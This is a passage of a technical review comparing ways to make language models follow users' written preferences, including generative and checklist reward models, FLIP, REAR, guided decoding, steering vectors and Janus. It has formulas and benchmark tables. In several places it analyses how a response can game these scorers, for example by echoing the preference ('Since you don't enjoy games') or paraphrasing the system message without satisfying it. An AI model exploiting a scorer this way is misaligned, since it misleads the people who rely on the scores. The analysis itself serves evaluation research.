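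The reward depends only on the verdict, so a critique with poor reasons gets the same reward as one with good reasons if both lead to the same choice. *EnGRICH* (2026) includes a way to measure how well a critique's reasons match those people gave. GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback on a pair of responses into a checklist of reasons, extracts the separate claims from a reward model's critique, and matches the two lists one to one. A critique does well if it recovers the reasons on the checklist without adding many others.

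### Adding up votes

Because DeepSeek-GRM writes different criteria each time it samples, it can evaluate the same responses repeatedly and add up the scores. The final score of response i after k evaluations is

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is its score in evaluation j. The software shuffles the responses before each evaluation to offset any preference for one position. The sum also separates responses more finely than a single score from 1 to 10.

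The programming example shows three such evaluations. The task is to write a JavaScript function that lists the terms of a number sequence. One line of response 1 adds an extra term by mistake, while response 2 is correct. The meta score in the last column comes from another model and is explained below.

| Evaluation | Response 1 | Response 2 | Meta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
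| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | |

The first evaluation wrongly finds a mistake in both responses and ties them. The other two find the real mistake, so the correct response wins the vote.

A simple sum gives poor evaluations the same weight as good ones. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a meta reward model, an ordinary reward model that takes the conversation, the responses and an evaluation as input and predicts whether the evaluation picked the right response. The system adds up only the half of the evaluations with the highest meta scores. In the example, the mistaken evaluation gets by far the lowest meta score, so the system drops it, which leaves 12 points against 19.

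The next table gives average accuracy on the four sets of tests.

| Evaluations | All votes | Best-rated half |
|---|---|---|
| 1, sampled at temperature 0.5 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the first eight evaluations. Its size also depends on the baseline. One evaluation at temperature zero already scores 69.9%, and 32 votes improve on that by only 1.1 points, or 2.9 with filtering. Filtering eight evaluations works better than adding up 32 unfiltered ones, so a scorer with limited computing power should probably use some of it to check critiques.

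With 32 votes, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% on RewardBench alone, about the same as a 671-billion-parameter version scored with one evaluation. The larger version had less fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

### A user's preference among the model's criteria

The student in the neuroscience example stated their preferences in the question. If a user's preference is outside the scorer's input, such as in an earlier chat, the criteria are only a guess at what matters to that user. Training favors criteria that predict the preferred responses in the data, and those criteria may not suit this user.

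Even when DeepSeek-GRM is shown a user's preference, the default prompt tells it to refer to four general criteria in every evaluation, and these can conflict with the preference. Under "level of detail", an answer that is very brief and lacks necessary details gets 1 or 2 points, such as a simple conclusion without an explanation. A user who writes "just the answer, please" wants that kind of conclusion. The following invented scores show how the criteria could work against the request.

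| General criterion | One-line answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction adherence | 10 | 5 |
| Usefulness | 8 | 10 |
| Level of detail | 2 | 10 |
| Relevance | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 7.5 | 8.0 |

If the model weighs the criteria equally, the long answer wins even though it doesn't follow the request. Adding votes cancels random errors but not shared ones, so if all 32 evaluations share this bias, the long answer still wins by 256 to 240. The meta reward model may also miss the problem, since it learned which choices count as right from the same kind of data. Without the detail criterion, the short answer would win, with an average of 9.3 against 7.3.

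The simplest remedy is to supply the preference as a criterion, give it priority, and remove any general criterion that conflicts with it. DeepSeek-GRM's design allows for supplied criteria, but Liu and colleagues did not test it with users' preferences. In the closest experiment, they supplied criteria selected from those GPT-4o had generated, and the model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 78.3% to 77.0%. So outside criteria do not necessarily reduce its accuracy much, but these described generally good answers, which is an easier standard to follow than an unusual taste.

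In another experiment, on questions with checkable solutions, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6% when the prompt included the correct answer. A preference is harder to apply than an answer key, so this result does not establish how well the model would follow a preference.

Some criteria are sensible but impossible for the model to check. In one case, a user complained that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier answer were wrong, and DeepSeek-GRM gave 30% of the weight to accurate real-time prices. One response admitted that it had no live data and explained where to find prices, while the other listed new ones. The critique credited the second response with accurate prices, though the model could not look them up. DeepSeek-GRM still scored the first response higher, 7 to 5. The benchmark counts this as an error, though a user who dislikes invented figures might well agree with the score.

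### Working backwards from the response

A small language model may be unable to write a useful critique. FLIP, the method in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026), instead shows the model only the response and asks it to infer the instruction that most plausibly produced it. The response gets a high score if the inferred instruction resembles the real one. For example, if the response to "Which animal symbolises the United States?" is "pandas", the small model may infer a question about China, and the response gets a low score.

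The measure of resemblance is a simple word count, after removing capitals, punctuation and articles:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in real instruction} + \text{words in inferred instruction}}$$

Suppose the real instruction is "List three causes of the French Revolution" and the inferred one is "Give an overview of the French Revolution, focusing on its causes". Without articles, the first has six words and the second has nine, with four in common, so the score is 8/15, or 0.53.

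The researchers tested 13 models with up to eight billion parameters, and six with 12 to 32 billion, on choosing the best of four responses. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also had the same models judge the responses in three ways: rating them one at a time, ranking all four, and comparing pairs. For each row, the table gives the judging method with the best average.

| Type of question | Judging, small models | FLIP, small models | Judging, larger models | FLIP, larger models |
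|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 27.3% | 59.6% | 47.3% | 70.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 20.0% | 27.9% | 32.9% | 27.9% |
| Precise instructions | 18.0% | 23.3% | 21.5% | 24.5% |
| Mathematics | 21.2% | 27.2% | 36.1% | 26.3% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that small models do better this way because they are better at producing text than at evaluating it. Writing a likely instruction is close to what a language model does throughout its training. Another of their tests fits this explanation, since average accuracy fell from 37.4% to 21.0% when four small Qwen3 models had to rate the similarity of the two instructions themselves. Larger models are better judges, which would explain why they do better at judging facts and mathematics directly.

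Part of FLIP's advantage probably comes from how the test was scored. The test counted ties and badly formatted outputs as wrong, which helps explain why small judges did worse than guessing. FLIP doesn't need the model to produce a score in a set format, and its word counts are less likely to tie than ratings from 1 to 10.

The row on precise instructions matters most for written preferences, and FLIP did no better than chance on it. An invented example shows one reason. A user writes "Explain why the sky is blue. Be concise." From a short answer, the model correctly infers "Briefly explain why the sky is blue", which scores 0.77. From a long answer, it infers "Explain why the sky is blue", which scores 0.83. The long answer scores higher because "briefly" doesn't match "concise", so correctly inferring the request for brevity only adds a mismatched word.

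FLIP has a variant for system messages that could isolate the preference. It shows the model the user's question as well as the response, and asks it to infer only the system message. But "Be concise" and "Keep answers brief" would score zero because they share no words. FLIP also works best on long responses, which contain more clues, so it serves people who want short ones poorly. And a long answer could begin "Here is a concise explanation", which would help the model infer the preference without satisfying it. FLIP remained more accurate than judges when bad responses included a paraphrase of the instruction, but it has no specific defence against this trick.

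FLIP worked better as a training signal than the row on precise instructions would suggest. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 75.4% before training on IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check. Training with FLIP scores from Qwen3-1.7B raised that to 81.3%, compared with 78.0% when Qwen3-1.7B acted as a judge instead.

Wang and colleagues also propose writing critiques by comparing the inferred instruction with the real one. A requirement found only in the real instruction is probably one that the response missed, and one found only in the inferred instruction may be something nobody asked for. For example, if a user wants a concise answer with sources and the inferred instruction doesn't mention sources, the critique can recommend adding them. They have not yet tested this.

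## Scoring with the model's own probabilities: REAR

In FLIP, even a correct guess can score badly if its wording differs from the user's. Software that can read a model's token probabilities can score a finished response without a guess, by computing how likely the model was to write it with and without the stated preference in the prompt. If adding "no games, please" makes a response more likely, the response probably suits someone who dislikes games. This lets the policy model score its own responses, with no reward model or judge.

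*REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), short for "realignment reward", turns this comparison into a score for ranking responses. *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO* (Song, Fan and colleagues) had already introduced a scorer based on a related comparison, between the same model with and without examples in its prompt.

### A question reward and a preference reward

The derivation starts from the reweighted distribution in the background section, which gives more probability to responses with higher rewards. Zhang and colleagues work backwards, taking a model's probabilities as given and finding the reward that would have produced them. They count the original model's log-probabilities as part of the reward. For the question alone, this gives

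$$r_q(x, y) = \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) + c$$

where c is the same for every response to the question. With the preference in the prompt, the reward is β log π(y|x, z) plus another constant. They split this second reward into two parts:

$$r(x, z, y) = r_q(x, y) + \alpha\, r_p(x, z, y)$$

The question reward, r_q, measures how well the response answers the question. The preference reward, r_p, measures how well the response fits z, and α is the weight the model already gives to the preference. Apart from a constant, the term α r_p equals β times the difference between the two log-probabilities.

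Realignment means replacing α with a weight λ times as large. The constants and β don't affect the ranking of responses, so they drop out, which leaves the score

$$S = (1 - \lambda) \log \pi(y \mid x) + \lambda \log \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

The same score is easier to read as

$$S = \log \pi(y \mid x) + \lambda \big[\log \pi(y \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term is how much the preference changes the response's log-probability. At λ = 0 the preference has no effect on the score, and at λ = 1 the score is the ordinary log-probability of the response under the full prompt. The paper's default is λ = 20, which multiplies the difference by 20.

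In the paper's example, a user wants enjoyable ways to study maths but dislikes gamification. Suppose response A suggests a study group and response B suggests an app with points and levels. The log-probabilities below are invented. They are negative, so a value closer to zero means more likely.

| Response | Without z | With z | Difference | Score at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, study group | −40 | −38 | +2 | −40 + 40 = 0 |
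| B, app with points | −35 | −36 | −1 | −35 − 20 = −55 |

When the prompt includes the preference, B is about seven times as likely as A, so a system that picked the more likely response would recommend the app. But adding the preference made A about seven times as likely as before and reduced B to about a third of its earlier likelihood. REAR gives more weight to that change and picks A. It would make the same choice here with any λ above 5/3.

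In the blend of askers described earlier, stating the preference for brevity made a short correct answer 2.5 times as likely, and seeing such an answer raised the probability that the asker wanted brevity by the same factor. A large difference therefore means that the response is strong evidence of the user's preference.

As with FLIP, however, a response can reveal a preference without satisfying it. Suppose an answer opens with "Since you don't enjoy games", which has a log-probability of −25 without the preference and −5 with it. At λ = 20, the opening alone adds 375 to the score. This is far more than the gap between A and B, so the answer could recommend the app and still get the highest score.

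### Any model is optimal for some reward

Zhang and colleagues justify the derivation by saying that the model was trained on massive datasets and is therefore optimal for a combined reward. Almost any model meets this assumption, because a model that gives every response some probability is optimal for the reward β log π(y|x), however well or badly it was trained. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses the term "induced reward" for the reward that a policy implies in this way.

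The split into two rewards assumes just as little about the model, since the proof defines the preference reward as the scaled difference between the other two. It would hold for a model that ignored z, whose preference reward would be the same for every response. It would also hold for a model that wrote longer answers when asked to be concise. That model's preference reward would favour longer answers, and REAR would amplify the mistake by a factor of twenty.

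The mathematics therefore shows what REAR amplifies, but not whether the user wants it. REAR helps only if reading the preference already shifts the model's probabilities in the right direction. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens, and whether λ can be as high as 20 without spoiling the answers.

### Best-of-N and tree search

For best-of-N, the system samples 16 responses at temperature 1.0 with the preference in the prompt. Generating each response also produces one of the two log-probabilities. To get the other, the system removes the preference from the prompt and runs the model once over the finished response. This is much faster than generating the response because the model can process all the tokens at once.

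REAR can also score an unfinished response, because the log-probabilities are sums over tokens. This makes it suitable for diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which selects among partial responses while developing several of them separately. The search starts with four separate beginnings. For each, it samples four versions of the next line, scores them and continues from a high-scoring one. It repeats this at every line break until the responses are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

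A made-up example shows why this might work better for the same amount of text. Suppose an answer has three lines, each line has a 30% chance of suiting the user, and the scorer makes no mistakes. A complete draft then suits the user 2.7% of the time, and best-of-16 finds such a draft 35% of the time. In the tree search, at least one of four versions of a line suits the user 76% of the time, so one beginning leads to an answer that suits the user 44% of the time. With four beginnings, the search succeeds 90% of the time.

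The theory gives less support for scoring partial responses than complete ones. The terms that represent the value of future text cancel out for a complete response, but one remains for a partial response, and the score omits it. The search can therefore choose a beginning that already fits the preference over one that would have led to a better answer.

### Results on PrefEval and Multifaceted Bench

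The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They compared REAR with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and with best-of-16 using the same model as judge. The tests included PrefEval and Multifaceted Bench, which gives each question its own written preferences and scoring rubric. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, except on the multiple-choice questions.

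| Test | Greedy | Best-of-16, model as judge | Best-of-16, REAR | Tree search, REAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, explicit preference | 67.0 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| Same, after 5 inserted turns | 13.3 | 16.0 | 29.9 | 33.4 |
| Same, after 100 inserted turns | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| PrefEval, multiple choice | 71.5 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| PrefEval, preference mentioned in passing | 12.0 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
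| Multifaceted Bench | 75.3 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 |

All of these methods had the preference in their context, so the gains are in addition to any from prompting. With no inserted turns, REAR adds 7 points with best-of-16 and nearly 11 with tree search. The judge is a rather weak baseline, because it was told to assess whether a response was helpful, harmless and accurate in following instructions, without singling out the preference. REAR also did better than best-of-16 with a Skywork reward model on three of four tasks. This is less surprising because such reward models responded little to written standards in IF-RewardBench.

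After five inserted turns, greedy decoding scores only 13.3, and REAR more than doubles that. The preference evidently still affects the model's probabilities, though it rarely determines the answer. But most of the loss from the inserted turns remains. If each sample followed the preference independently 13.3% of the time, at least one of sixteen would do so 90% of the time. Best-of-16 scored 29.9, so either the samples for a given question tend to fail together, or REAR often fails to pick the ones that follow the preference. After 100 turns, the preference has little effect left for REAR to amplify, and restating it is a remedy that takes less compute.

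On Multifaceted Bench, the gains are only 1.0 and 1.5 points, and they depend on λ. Tree search scored 74.5 at λ = 3, below greedy decoding, and best-of-16 lost its whole advantage at λ = 50.

The method also worked on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another family. Its explicit PrefEval score rose from 74.6 to 78.4 with best-of-16 and to 86.4 with tree search, and its Multifaceted Bench score again rose by about a point.

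Achieving these gains takes more time. On PrefEval, best-of-16 with REAR took 14 times as long as greedy decoding, and tree search took 48 times as long. Using the model as a judge took 20 times as long as greedy decoding because the model had to write out its verdicts.

### How much weight to give the preference

As λ rises, the selected responses follow the preference more closely but become less helpful. Zhang and colleagues measured preference following by averaging two grades, one for not violating the preference and one for acknowledging it. Opening with "Since you don't enjoy games" would raise the acknowledgment grade, so part of the improvement may come from responses that mention the preference more often.

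The overall score balances the two effects. For best-of-16 on explicit preferences, it was 71.9 at λ = 3, 74.1 at λ = 20 and 71.4 at λ = 50. Tree search did best at λ = 3, where it scored the 77.7 shown in the table, compared with 76.3 at λ = 20. When the researchers chose λ on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, in seven of eight cases they got the value they had already used. The default is therefore reasonable, at least on these benchmarks.

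The published PrefEval sweep starts at λ = 3, so it omits λ = 1, where REAR picks the response that is most likely under the full prompt. That control would show how much of the gain comes from amplifying the preference. On Ping-Pong, a role-playing test, tree search did best at λ = 1, so its small improvement, from 2.97 to 3.03, did not come from extra weight on the preference.

REAR also depends on having a relevant preference to amplify. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, greedy decoding without any preference text scored 74.6%. Best-of-16 with REAR scored 82.6% with a preference for a rigorous mathematician who double-checks results, and 81.8% with a simple request for a step-by-step solution. With a description of a creative fiction writer, it scored 74.8%, about the same as greedy decoding.

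This result rules out that any extra text would help, but it doesn't isolate the scorer's effect, because the text was also in the prompt that produced the candidates. The fiction prompt may have made those candidates worse. The experiment also didn't test an unrelated preference on an open-ended question, where a bad choice is harder to detect.

### Changing each next token

REAR compares responses after the model has written them, or written part of them. The same comparison can instead change the probabilities from which the model draws each token. This is how classifier-free guidance works, a technique that Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted from image generation. For each possible next token w, it computes

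$$\log \hat{p}(w) = \log p(w) + \gamma \big[\log p(w \mid z) - \log p(w)\big]$$

where both probabilities also depend on the question and the text so far. Software rescales the results to add up to one and draws the next token. The formula matches REAR's, with a guidance strength γ in place of λ, but the effect is different because the change applies at every step.

Suppose the next word has a 60% chance of being "game" and a 40% chance of being "group", and adding the preference "no games, please" makes the two equally likely. At γ = 3, "group" has a 69% chance. At γ = 20, it is practically certain, so such a high setting would be unwise here.

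Guidance can make a rare token far too likely even at γ = 3. Suppose a third word has a probability of one in a million without the preference and one in ten thousand with it. The preference makes the word 100 times as likely, and guidance cubes that factor, so the word ends up with a 47% chance. REAR can't do this because it only chooses among responses that the model wrote by ordinary sampling, so it can use a much larger weight without producing gibberish.

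Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on GPT4All, an early open chatbot that often ignored its system message. They compared each edited system message, such as one asking for a sad response, with the default message instead of an empty prompt, so that guidance would amplify only the edit. In one example, the model was told to respond enthusiastically to a question about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It gave a neutral summary with ordinary sampling, but with guidance its answer began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

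Human raters compared guided and ordinary answers without knowing which was which. At γ = 3, they chose the guided answer 75% of the time for following the system message and 52% of the time for relevance to the user's question. Relevance declined from γ = 4 onwards. This is the same trade-off as with λ, and the example also shows that a model can follow an instruction closely but inappropriately.

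Guidance needs two passes through the model for each token. It also makes the outputs less varied, which matters if a scorer will choose among them. With a small programming model, a guidance strength of 1.1 raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 11.0% to 11.8%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 100 attempts from 22.0% to 20.1%.

### Linear Alignment and Amulet

*Linear Alignment* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) also uses the difference that a preference makes to the model's next-token probabilities. It updates these probabilities once, with a formula that needs no training. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that one update is too basic, so their method, *Amulet*, repeats the update many times for each token.

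Amulet starts from the model's next-token distribution when the preference is in the prompt. In each round, it raises the probability of tokens that are more likely under the current distribution than they would be without the preference. Penalties keep the result close to both the starting distribution and the previous round's distribution. A closed-form solution makes each round quick to compute.

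This sounds quite different from classifier-free guidance, but a little algebra shows that every round produces a distribution of exactly the same form. The rounds only change the strength. With the settings chosen in the Amulet paper, the strength starts at 1 and follows

$$\gamma_{t+1} = \frac{20(\gamma_1 + \dots + \gamma_t) + 20t + \gamma_t}{20t + 1}$$

The guidance strength reaches about 4.5 at 20 iterations, 5.6 at 60 and 6.1 at 100. This fits the reported results, in which most of the improvement came by 20 iterations, most runs did best between 40 and 80, and performance then declined. Zhang, Bai and colleagues suggest that too many iterations overfit an imperfect estimate of what the user wants. In terms of guidance, the strength becomes too high.

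The main tests of Amulet used four open models, four sets of questions and four preferences: creative, verbose, concise and uplifting answers. The instruction-following part of ArmoRM, a reward model, scored the answers. Amulet had the best score in 75% of the 64 combinations, Linear Alignment in 20%, and putting the preference in the prompt in 2%. For conciseness with Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 0.38 without the preference, 0.42 with it in the prompt, 0.51 with Linear Alignment and 0.57 with Amulet. But for verbosity with Qwen2 7B, Amulet scored 0.30, below the 0.31 for answers without the preference.

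Amulet and Linear Alignment did less well in the REAR experiments, where Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran both methods with default settings. On explicit PrefEval preferences, Amulet scored 68.5 and Linear Alignment 64.2, compared with 67.0 for greedy decoding. On the multiple-choice version, Linear Alignment scored 78.0, almost level with REAR, while Amulet scored slightly below greedy decoding.

One likely reason for the difference is the kind of preference. A request for a creative answer can affect nearly every word, so a push at every token helps. A dislike of jazz matters at only a few points in a travel plan, and pushing at the other tokens may only make the plan worse. The tests also used different models and graders, so this explanation is a guess.

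Amulet took 92 times as long as greedy decoding in these experiments, although the Amulet paper describes the overhead of the iterations as negligible. Software probably explains part of the gap, since REAR ran on an optimised engine and Amulet ran on its authors' own code. Both Amulet and Linear Alignment ran out of memory on the longer conversations.

### Trained guidance and written attributes

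The methods so far rely on the policy model's own response to z, which may be weak or wrong. *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gets the signal from a separate model trained on preference data. At each step, *PAD* takes the policy model's ten most likely next tokens, uses the trained model to score them according to the user's written preference, and picks the token with the best combined score. The limit of ten prevents it from picking a very unlikely token.

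GPT-4 compared the results with answers from the unguided base model. For a single preference (helpful, harmless or humorous), PAD won 84% of the time on average, against 78% for putting the preference in the prompt. When all three applied at once, the figures were 78% and 76%. PAD took two to three times as long to generate an answer and needed about 17 gigabytes of extra memory. That is a lot of extra time and memory for a two-point gain on combined preferences, although the same trained model also worked with other policy models without retraining.

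*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) instead uses the log-probabilities to describe a preference that the user never wrote down. It starts with pairs of responses from which the user chose one. From a list of 42 attributes, such as "concise" and "formal", it looks for three that make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. When a new question arrives, it finds the most similar earlier question and adds that question's attributes to the prompt.

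The matching step allows for preferences that change with the topic. One person in the data preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for last-minute study tips. On a summarisation dataset, this method's answers beat the base model's 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Drift, which adjusts each token, won 66% to 69% of the time. Ordinary prompting may be enough once the system has found the right words.

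### Steering vectors for writing preferences

Another approach is to intervene before the model computes its probabilities. Each layer of the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to some trait, such as formality. Adding a formality vector to the activations while the model writes should make the text more formal, without any instruction in the prompt.

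*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested steering vectors for 36 writing preferences on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. To make each vector, the researchers had the model write responses with and without the preferred trait, averaged the activations in each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They then tuned the steering layer and strength to express the trait as much as possible while keeping the text coherent. Language models graded both trait expression and coherence.

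Some traits worked well in both models, including bullet points, step-by-step structure, and formal and informal tone. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the least successful. Subbiah and colleagues point out that the successful traits are common in language models' writing and mostly affect the whole text, while rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines. Steering with the same strength at every token is poorly suited to a trait that should appear only in certain places.

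Good results on short questions also didn't reliably carry over to emails and summaries. The results were worse for summaries, perhaps because an impersonal task leaves less room for style. Headers and second-person narration transferred badly in both models, although tweet style became stronger. A developer who tunes a vector on general questions therefore can't assume it will work in an email assistant.

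Real users often want several things at once, and combining preferences was the hardest test. Combining two vectors lowered the expression of each trait by an average of 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. The methods that best preserved the traits often made the text incoherent. The best compromise scaled the vectors to equal length, averaged them and applied the result at layer 20. Expression still fell by 20 points in Qwen and 23 in Llama, and one trait tended to dominate the other. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the requested traits at all.

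Better tuning might recover some of the loss, but the right strength seems to change with the number of vectors, so each new preference could require retuning. The experiment used only two small models and didn't compare the vectors with simply writing all four preferences in the prompt.

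## Training on written preferences: Janus and checklist feedback

A developer has to tune a steering vector for each trait, and best-of-16 with REAR generates sixteen answers for each one it returns. A model trained to follow written preferences needs neither step, because a single ordinary sample already follows them. Training on PRS samples achieved this on a small scale, and training Qwen3-8B with RewardAnything achieved it for a single principle. Two larger projects tried to make a model follow any preference a user might write. Janus learned by imitating answers written for many different preferences, while checklist feedback scores a model's own answers against requirements drawn from each request.

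### Three preferences for every instruction

In early 2024, open models often failed to follow unfamiliar system messages. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) suspected that the cause was the training data, where the system message was usually a generic line such as "You are a helpful assistant". A model doesn't learn to follow system messages if they never change the right answer. The researchers therefore built the Multifaceted Collection, which pairs each of about 66,000 instructions with three different system messages, each with its own answer.

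Janus's training data began with 107 handwritten values under four headings: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. The tones ranged from cheerful to self-pitying. Given some of these values as examples, GPT-4 Turbo wrote four preferences for an instruction, one per heading. It turned them into a one-paragraph system message, then wrote an answer to match. Without the headings, GPT-4 Turbo sometimes suggested irrelevant preferences, such as an interest in nutrition for a maths problem about apples, or gave away the solution.

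In one training example, a user wants a Python function that reports which of two strings is longer. The system message tells the model to give code straight away, show several approaches, and write for someone who knows basic programming. The target answer gives a one-line function, then a longer version that reports the result in words. A user who cared more about the concepts would need a different answer.

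Lee and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a base model, to reproduce all 197,000 answers, and called the result Janus. The table summarises two answers Janus gave to a test question that asks which event caused the other, sunlight filling a room or someone opening the curtains.

| System message | Janus's answer |
|---|---|
| A mentor who explains cause and effect with plain logic and avoids unfounded assumptions | Opening the curtains uncovers the window and lets the light in. The answer ends by labelling the cause and the effect. |
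| A physics tutor for someone with a moderate grasp of physics | Light travels from the Sun as photons. Closed curtains absorb, reflect or transmit it, depending on the material, and opening them clears its path. |

The conclusion is the same, but the explanation changes with the message. GPT-4 answered in fewer than 100 words each time, while Janus used several times as many. For such a simple question, some users would prefer GPT-4's answers.

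The researchers also trained a version on pairs of answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses the same loss as the reward models in the background section, but it gets each answer's score from the model being trained, π′, and a frozen copy of the starting model, π:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi'(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

An answer's score rises when training makes it more likely than it was at the start. DPO therefore raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. Here x includes the system message. The chosen answer was written for that message, and the rejected answer was written for the same instruction with a different system message. Both could be good answers, so the written preference was often the only basis for choosing between them.

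### Janus on unfamiliar preferences

The test set, Multifaceted Bench, has 921 combinations of an instruction and a new system message. Human judges preferred Janus's answer to the other model's, or rated both as good, in 75% of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, 72% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66% with GPT-4. The judges also saw a reference answer written by GPT-4 Turbo, the model Janus had learned to imitate. This may have favoured Janus, whose answers were about as long as the references and longer than the other models' answers.

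GPT-4 Turbo also scored the answers from 1 to 5. Mistral 7B Instruct averaged 3.93, Janus 4.17 and the DPO version 4.24. To find out where the gain came from, Lee and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on four versions of the data.

| System messages in training | Answers in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 |
| Generic | Generally helpful | 3.87 |
| None | Written for a preference | 4.01 |
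| Written preferences | Written for that preference | 4.17 |

The full method gains 0.29 points over the first row, but 0.13 of that comes from the answers alone, without the model seeing the preferences behind them. Another result also suggests that the test partly measures general quality. When the researchers removed the system message at test time, Janus's score fell only slightly, although the scoring criteria still came from the missing preference. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a model could score well without knowing what the user wanted.

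Janus gained little from seeing each instruction with several preferences. A version trained on one system message per instruction scored 4.14, 0.03 below the full Janus. Adding DPO to the one-message version raised its score to 4.24. The model may therefore learn more from pairs that directly contrast two preferences than from extra answers to imitate.

A model trained to imitate a teacher's answers also learns the teacher's mistakes. When annotators checked the test set's reference answers, they found that 23.7% followed the instruction but not the system message. GPT-4 Turbo had written the training answers in much the same way, and nobody checked all of them by hand. The preferences were also long descriptions of a role, so the test gives little evidence about how well the model follows a short request such as "no games, please".

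A reward model trained on the same pairs began to reward answers that simply paraphrased the system message, a weakness that REAR shares. More training on ordinary human comparisons of helpfulness prevented this. Best-of-64 sampling with the resulting reward model raised the DPO version's score from 4.24 to 4.31.

### From a request to a checklist

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) took 130,000 user instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They had a language model turn each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Ideally, an answer is acceptable if and only if it gets a yes to every question.

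To write a checklist for each instruction, the researchers had four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, attempt the task. The 72-billion-parameter version then looked at the attempts, listed the ways they could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. Asking a model to list the requirements directly from the instruction is simpler, but these lists tend to repeat the instruction and miss requirements that it only implies. On FollowBench, which adds requirements to a request one at a time, 75.3% of answers met every requirement after training with the attempt-based checklists, compared with 72.8% after training with the simpler lists.

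In early experiments, the trained model sometimes described the answer it should have given instead of giving it. The SALMON researchers had seen similar behavior and added extra principles in response. Viswanathan and colleagues added one item with a weight of 100 to every checklist. It measures whether the answer addresses the request without off-topic material and has a suitable tone, such as professional or friendly.

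To train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the system samples two answers to each instruction. The larger model scores both from 0 to 100 on every item, 25 times, and the system averages the results. If code can check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a particular word, the larger model also writes a small program that gives 0 or 100, and the system averages this with the larger model's score. The answer with the higher weighted average across items becomes the chosen answer for DPO. The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item.

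One example shows why separate questions help. A user wants "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. A judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of words from several languages. When the same judge used the checklist, it gave the translation 95 and the jumble 0. The program alone would not have helped here, because it gave both responses 100.

### Two messages about the rent

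Suppose a user writes: "Remind my flatmate Sam that the rent is due on Friday. Keep it friendly and under 30 words." The model samples two messages:

- **Warm:** "Hi Sam! Hope your week is going well. Just a little reminder that our rent is due on Friday. No stress at all, and if you need a hand with anything, give me a shout. Thanks so much!"
- **Curt:** "Rent is due Friday. Don't be late."

The warm message has 38 words and the curt one has seven. The weights and scores below are invented.

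| Item | Weight | Warm | Curt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the message under 30 words? | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Does it remind Sam that the rent is due on Friday? | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Is it friendly? | 80 | 95 | 15 |
| Is it on topic, with a suitable tone? | 100 | 85 | 50 |
| Weighted average | | 76.6 | 68.9 |

For the first item, the program gives the warm message 0 and the judge, which is bad at counting, gives it 60, so the average is 30. The warm message still wins, even though it breaks the only limit that a program can check exactly, because the added item counts tone a second time. Without that item, the curt message would win by 75.7 to 73.6.

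DPO uses only the ranking of the two messages. It makes the warm one more likely and the curt one less likely, regardless of the score margin and even though the warm one broke the word limit. "Hi Sam, quick reminder that rent's due Friday. Thanks!" would satisfy every item, but training can reward it only if the model samples it. With only two samples per instruction, sometimes both fail an item, and training still rewards the one with the higher score.

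### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the preferred answers for DPO: checklists, two ordinary reward models, and the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. The next table shows the results for the trained 7-billion-parameter model. The first three tests cover specific requirements, and the last two are general.

| Source of the preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
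|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
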